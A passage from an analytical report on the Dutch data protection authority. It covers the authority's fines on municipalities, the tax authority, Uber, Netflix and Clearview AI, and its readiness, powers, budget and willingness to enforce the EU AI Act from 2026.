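| Tax authority, second nationality | €2.75 million | about 1.4 million | about €2 |
| Tax authority, FSV | €3.7 million | 244,273 | about €15 |
| Ede | €25,000 | 34 | about €735 |
| Delft | €25,000 | 16 | about €1,560 |
| Social affairs ministry | none | at least 238 | none |

The equal fines for Delft and Ede are odd. Only four people within Delft's administration had access to its file, and the municipality shared it only with its lawyer. Ede's file covered twice as many people as Delft's and included photographs. Ede shared it with the police, the public prosecutor, the national counterterrorism coordinator, two other municipalities and the social affairs ministry, which was not sanctioned.

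Some of the AP's reasons for leniency were sound. The national government had pressed municipalities to act against radicalisation and had paid for the research in the cases known to the AP. But in Delft's case the AP also gave much weight to the "relatively short" duration of the violation, which by the AP's own dates lasted from March 2018 to October 2021.

Delay also limited the AP's options. It fined the municipalities only for having and using the files, because it could no longer punish the research itself, which was more than five years old. The newspaper NRC had written about the bureau in October 2021, when Delft's file was less than four years old. Faster action might not have led to much heavier fines, though, because Delft received its file before the GDPR applied.

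### Fewer investigations, larger fines

The AP attributes the fall in completed investigations since 2019 to its choice of fewer, larger cases. Eight of the 16 it completed in 2023 concerned security, mainly border-control systems, which left only eight for the rest of the government and the private sector. In 2024 it completed 19, three of them on security, so the number of other investigations doubled to 16. The AP still said it had practically no room for investigations on its own initiative.

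The AP imposed only six fines in 2024, two fewer than the year before, but the amounts rose enormously. Besides the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, the AP fined three times in 2024 for these violations:

- Uber had to pay €10 million because it did not tell European drivers clearly how long it kept their data and where it sent them, and made it difficult for them to exercise their privacy rights.
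- Uber received a second fine, of €290 million, for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without adequate protection.
- Netflix had to pay €4.75 million for not telling customers clearly enough what it did with their data.

These cases partly support the AP's explanation. The AP spent years investigating Uber with the French authority and coordinated the larger fine with other European regulators. The Netflix case also shows how slow this approach can be, since the AP opened it in 2019 and took five years to impose a fine.

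Uber said it would contest the €290 million fine. Under Dutch law, an objection suspends a fine, and the AP collects the money only when the decision is final. The amounts announced for 2024 therefore reflect how severe the AP wanted to be, but are a poor guide to what companies paid.

The larger Uber fine was 78 times the tax authority's fine for FSV, its secret blacklist. Netflix was also fined more than the tax authority, for an unclear privacy statement. The main reason is that the AP applies European guidelines to companies, whose fines can rise with turnover, and its own fining rules to public bodies. This makes sense as deterrence, since a few million euros means little to Uber, but it makes the size of a fine a bad guide to how much people suffered.

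Large fines do not guarantee better behaviour by companies either. The AP had already fined Uber €600,000 in 2018. Booking.com is a more encouraging example. The AP fined it €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a data breach too late, made it report regularly on its precautions in 2023, and ended the extra supervision early in 2024. As with the tax authority, the effect of the fine is difficult to separate from that of the supervision.

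### Was the AP too strict?

Companies have mostly made the opposite criticism, that the AP fined lawful conduct. Their best evidence is the dispute over legitimate interest. The tennis association KNLTB had sold members' data to two sponsors without their consent, and the AP fined it on the view that a purely commercial interest can never be legitimate. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that view in October 2024, ruling that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not against the law.

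The tennis association had not yet won its case, however. An organisation that relies on a legitimate interest must also show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs those of the people whose data it uses. The Court left these questions to the Amsterdam district court, which still had to decide whether the fine was justified. The AP had erred by considering only the first condition, whether the interest was legitimate. It lost to VoetbalTV, a platform that filmed amateur football matches, for much the same reason, because it had not weighed all the company's interests there either.

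In its annual report for 2024, the AP acknowledged that the Court had not followed its stricter reading and wrote that it too was sometimes corrected. It referred organisations to new guidance from the European regulators and said it was considering whether to add its own. Its summary of the ruling was correct, but not much help to organisations that had spent years following a mistaken interpretation.

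Public bodies have also challenged the AP's fines. The AP fined the police €50,000 for using camera cars in Rotterdam during the coronavirus pandemic without first assessing the privacy risks. In October 2024 the district court in The Hague agreed that there had been a violation but reduced the fine to €30,000, partly because the police had acted at the very start of the outbreak.

The AP also fined the municipality of Enschede €600,000 in 2021 for counting visitors to its centre by picking up the wifi signals of their phones. It considered this an unnecessary intrusion for a municipality. Enschede took the case to court. Whatever the legal merits, the amount is hard to reconcile with the €25,000 fine for Delft, which had kept a secret file on the religion of named individuals. Enschede's measurements affected far more people, but if the number of people affected determined the fine, the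 tax authority's fines should have been much higher.

Completed appeal cases rose from 40 in 2023 to 60 in 2024. These include cases that the AP won, so the rise does not show that the courts were correcting it more often. The AP's defeats over legitimate interest matter beyond their number because so many organisations rely on this legal ground.

The people Zouridis and colleagues interviewed were divided over the AP's sterner style, partly on grounds of efficiency. Some supported the emphasis on enforcement, but several doubted that it was the best use of the AP's capacity and thought that practical guidance or a telephone call about a shortcoming would often achieve more. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fines are consistent, which is not entirely the AP's fault. Organisations often go to court to keep a sanction secret, and the AP cannot publish its decision until the proceedings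 are over. But the decisions on Delft, Ede and the social affairs ministry are public, and they are difficult to reconcile with one another even given the AP's reasons.

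## Whether the AP was ready to supervise AI

Since 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. The government wants it to enforce most of the AI Act too, an EU regulation that has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In its annual report for 2024, the AP wrote that it had too little capacity both to inform the public about algorithms and AI and to supervise them. Readiness also depends on legal powers, technical knowledge and willingness to enforce, and the AP had far more control over its willingness than over its powers or budget.

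### Powers the AP already had

The coordinating role came without new powers to investigate or fine. A department of the AP, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, works with other regulators and regularly reports on the risks of AI. For example, the AP's *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024) covered the effect of AI on public information in a democracy and the risks of systems that profile and select people.

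In a February position paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) proposed a cycle of democratic control for government algorithms. Elected representatives would set the limits, and agencies would disclose which systems they use. Courts of audit, ombudsmen and journalists would then check these systems and report back. The tax authority's false denial about second nationalities had already shown that disclosure is the weak point of such a cycle.

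The AP could enforce only through the GDPR, which applies whenever an algorithm uses personal data. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), a letter to parliament of 20 April, gives the cabinet's view that the AP already has ample powers over such algorithms.

The AP's own reading was broader still. In a footnote to their joint advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the AP and the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) wrote that the AP could already act when the use of personal data violated any right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the ban on discrimination and the protection of children.

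The AP's lack of powers under the AI Act is therefore a poor excuse for leaving government profiling alone, because profiling nearly always uses personal data, which the GDPR already covers. Those powers matter more for supervising the companies that build AI systems. If an employer uses recruitment software that treats applicants unfairly, the AP can act against the employer under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, it could also check whether the developer had managed the data and risks properly, even before anyone had applied for a job.

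### The plan of April 2026

In the letter of 20 April, the state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts, proposed ten national market surveillance authorities to enforce the act in their assigned areas. The AP would receive the largest share of the new work.

| Subject | Intended authority |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as manipulative AI | AP, with an exception for some practices of financial institutions |
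| Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | AP; the financial regulators AFM and DNB for financial institutions |
| High-risk uses in biometrics, education, employment, benefits and essential services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes | AP |
| Credit scores and premiums for health and life insurance | AFM and DNB; AP outside financial services |
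| Critical infrastructure | RDI and the transport inspectorate |
| Courts | The procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Five existing product inspectorates |

Supervising the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini is a task for the European Commission, not the AP. The RDI would be the national contact point and share coordination with the AP.

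The cabinet chose the AP for areas that had no obvious regulator. It argued that the AP was used to working across sectors, and that several smaller regulators would otherwise each have to build up knowledge of AI. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating the work, but it does not show that the AP could handle it. The Christian Democratic CDA asked whether it could in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of questions from five parliamentary groups about the plan. The right-wing party JA21 asked which regulator would make the final decision when responsibilities overlapped.

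The cabinet wants AI supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it. One board member would be responsible for it, and the AP could not take decisions under the AI Act without that member's consent. This should keep AI from becoming a side task at an authority with a long queue of privacy complaints. It could also create friction, because a discriminatory algorithm can easily violate both the GDPR and the AI Act, and the AP would then have to reconcile two separate lines of supervision. The CDA asked how the arrangement would work in practice.

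### A late law

The AP still needs a Dutch law before it can use the act's powers. The cabinet opened a six-week public consultation on the bill in April 2026. It then still needed advice from the Council of State and approval from both houses of parliament, and it could submit the bill to the House of Representatives only once it had secured all the funding. In August the AP was still only the "intended" supervisor of most high-risk systems, according to Monterie's article *AP waarschuwt* (Computable, 2026).

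The cabinet had accepted that the Dutch law would be late, because it wanted to design the supervision carefully. The AI Act binds companies and public bodies even without that law, and its bans have applied since February 2025. But the AP could not yet enforce these bans under the act itself, and JA21 asked how the cabinet would prevent an enforcement gap.

PRO, another of the five groups, argued that companies were still openly doing what the act prohibits, and gave Meta's scraping of facial images as an example. The example is weak because the act bans untargeted scraping to build facial-recognition databases, and the newspaper article PRO cited was about Meta's use of people's photos and posts for its AI. PRO's underlying question of who could step in before the Dutch law was ready was still a good one.

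The EU has given the AP more time to prepare for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and postponing the rules for these systems. The amending regulation, *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en Raad, 2026), dated 18 June, moves their start date from August 2026 to December 2027. The sixteen-month delay makes the late Dutch law much less harmful in this area, but it doesn't help with the bans that already apply.

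The AP bears little blame for the delay. The AP and the RDI sent the government interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024 and final advice on 7 November 2024. The cabinet adopted most of it but took another 17 months to present its plan. Computable reported that the two regulators had urged the government to decide quickly who would supervise what, since the first rules would apply from early 2025.

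Two senators, Fiers and Van de Sanden (2026), recorded in *Verslag van de rapporteurs van de Eerste Kamer* that the AP also objected to the EU amending the act before it was fully introduced, which could create new legal uncertainty. The AP particularly opposed weakening organisations' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. It already gave information about this duty and wanted to ask organisations how they met it as soon as it had the formal power.

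### Staff and money

The AP's algorithms department grew from 6.5 posts in 2023 to 18.5 in 2024, but that was still only about 6% of the AP's staff. The department's task was to coordinate, which is much less work than inspecting thousands of systems.

In their advice of November 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur said that they and the other regulators involved could take on AI supervision only with enough money and staff. The AP had an interest in this advice, which recommended a large new role for it. But it had developed the advice with many other regulators, and the joint council of Dutch inspectorates had approved it.

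The advice did not estimate what the AP's new role would cost. Even for AI in products such as machines and toys, where experienced inspectorates would do the work, the AP and the RDI did not yet know how many companies would need supervision. In April 2026 the intended authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost and whether they could carry them out.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) based its request for €100 million a year on its supervision of the GDPR and the rules for police and judicial data, and explicitly left out extra tasks. By that reasoning, supervising AI under the AI Act would require money on top of the €100 million.

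The AP's budget, however, will fall to €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and to €49.4 million in 2030, according to Monterie (2026) in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The cut for 2027 is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, and the 2027 budget is still well above the roughly €49 million planned in 2024. But the AP will have to make its largest savings from 2028, just after the rules for high-risk systems start to apply. The cabinet may still add money for the AI Act, because it has to fund the bill fully before submitting it. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, criticised the government rather than the AP, calling the cuts incomprehensible and saying that the rise of AI required a stronger regulator.

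Without enough new money, supervising AI could leave the AP with less capacity for its work on privacy. In its letter, the cabinet mentioned both extra funding and "reprioritisation" within existing budgets, which left this possibility open. PRO trusted the AP to do the work well but expected that it would have to choose between its tasks if the money fell short. The liberal party D66 asked the cabinet to confirm that new tasks would not put existing ones under pressure.

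Their concern is well founded, because the AP will receive some of the new work whether or not it has time for it. From December 2027, public bodies and companies that provide public services must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and report the result to the AP. The AP already struggles to handle complaints, and these reports will add to its workload. The market surveillance authorities must also jointly run a "sandbox", a service that advises developers on how to make new AI systems comply with the law.

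Zouridis and colleagues found that the AP chose to broaden its mission, so it is partly responsible for this risk. But the AI Act tasks are different, because the government has to assign them to someone, and giving them to other regulators would also have cost money.

### Technical expertise

Some people interviewed for the 2024 evaluation thought the AP lacked technical expertise. This is weak evidence about its readiness for the AI Act, since the evaluation did not examine AI supervision and most of the algorithms department's staff arrived after 2023. In 2026, D66 asked whether the intended authorities had enough technical knowledge of AI and JA21 pointed out that specialists were scarce, but neither party claimed to know how many the AP had.

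The AP's investigations of the tax authority and DUO suggest that it had more trouble finding systems than understanding their algorithms. It missed the FSV blacklist because it did not know the system existed, and more engineers would have solved that problem only if the AP also had time to look for such systems.

But the AI Act requires new kinds of knowledge. The cabinet noted that supervising the transparency duties takes different technical expertise from supervising high-risk systems. The AP will also have to learn product supervision, which follows an AI system from its developer to its user. In the 2024 advice, the RDI offered specialist support to the product inspectorates, but each authority would still need to know enough to judge the effects of AI in its own field.

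In August 2026 the AP invited organisations to join a trial of the new fundamental rights assessments. Participants could practise with the European reporting form, and the AP would comment on their approach. The trial also helps the AP prepare, because it can see what the reports look like more than a year before they become compulsory.

Monterie also wrote that Wolfsen's appointment in 2016 was purely political and that he had little prior knowledge of privacy law. His background may have affected how he led the AP, but it is very weak evidence of what his staff knew about AI ten years later.

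### Willingness to enforce

On 31 July 2026, the last day of Wolfsen's term, two human rights organisations asked his successor to enforce the law more. Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom, in *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), described several practices that they considered unlawful or harmful:

- The police used facial recognition without following privacy rules.
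- The police processed data unlawfully on a large scale to maintain public order. They had admitted in several legal proceedings that they had processed data unlawfully, but did not delete the records or change their methods.
- Public bodies kept using risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration despite its discriminatory effects.

The two organisations said the time for raising awareness was over. They argued that public bodies knew their duties but refused to change, so the AP had to firmly support citizens.

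The letter does not mention Wolfsen or claim that the AP lacked the capacity to supervise AI. Its criticism is in some ways more serious, because the AP did not need the AI Act to act against most of these practices. But the letter omits what the AP had already done, such as its investigation of DUO. The AP maintained that it was short of staff, and the letter offers no evidence that it was instead unwilling to act.

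In April 2026, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and two other organisations warned the senators Fiers and Van de Sanden about an EU proposal to relax the duty to register AI systems in a European database. Some high-risk systems might then not appear in the database as high-risk, which would make them harder to supervise. This was a criticism of the proposal, but it bears directly on the AP's position because the AP has repeatedly learned too late that a system existed.

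The AP's most forceful action against an AI company was its €30.5 million fine for Clearview AI, announced in September 2024. The American company had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and converted the faces into biometric codes so that its customers could identify people from a picture. The AP also ordered Clearview to stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more. Clearview did not file an objection and so lost its right to appeal, but it called the decision unlawful and unenforceable. It argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU.

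Other European authorities had already fined Clearview without changing its behaviour, so Wolfsen announced that the AP would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, alleging that the company had ignored the European decisions against it. This suggests that Clearview had not paid its fines or complied with the decisions.

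The Clearview case shows that the AP was prepared to punish an AI company severely under the GDPR, months before the AI Act's ban on this kind of scraping applied. The outcome is weak evidence about the AP's competence, because any European regulator would struggle to collect money from a company with no office in the EU. But the case does not resolve the criticism from Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom, which were asking for action against the Dutch police and other public bodies that cannot escape the AP's jurisdiction.

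A dispute over smart glasses, which can film people without their noticing, raised the same question after Wolfsen had left. In 2025 Bits of Freedom had asked the AP to act before the glasses became normal. On 19 November 2026 the AP published a study of six models and called the risks to users and bystanders very great. It advised consumers not to buy the glasses for now and urged manufacturers to take better account of the law. In Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), director Evelyn Austin accused the AP of refusing to do its job and demanded that the glasses be taken off the market.

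Austin has a point that advice to consumers is a mild response to risks the AP itself considers so serious. But the AP may not have been able to ban the glasses. The GDPR gives it power over those who process personal data, and a manufacturer does not necessarily process any when someone else films with its product. The AP would have stronger powers over products as a market surveillance authority, but only if the AI in the glasses fell under the AI Act.
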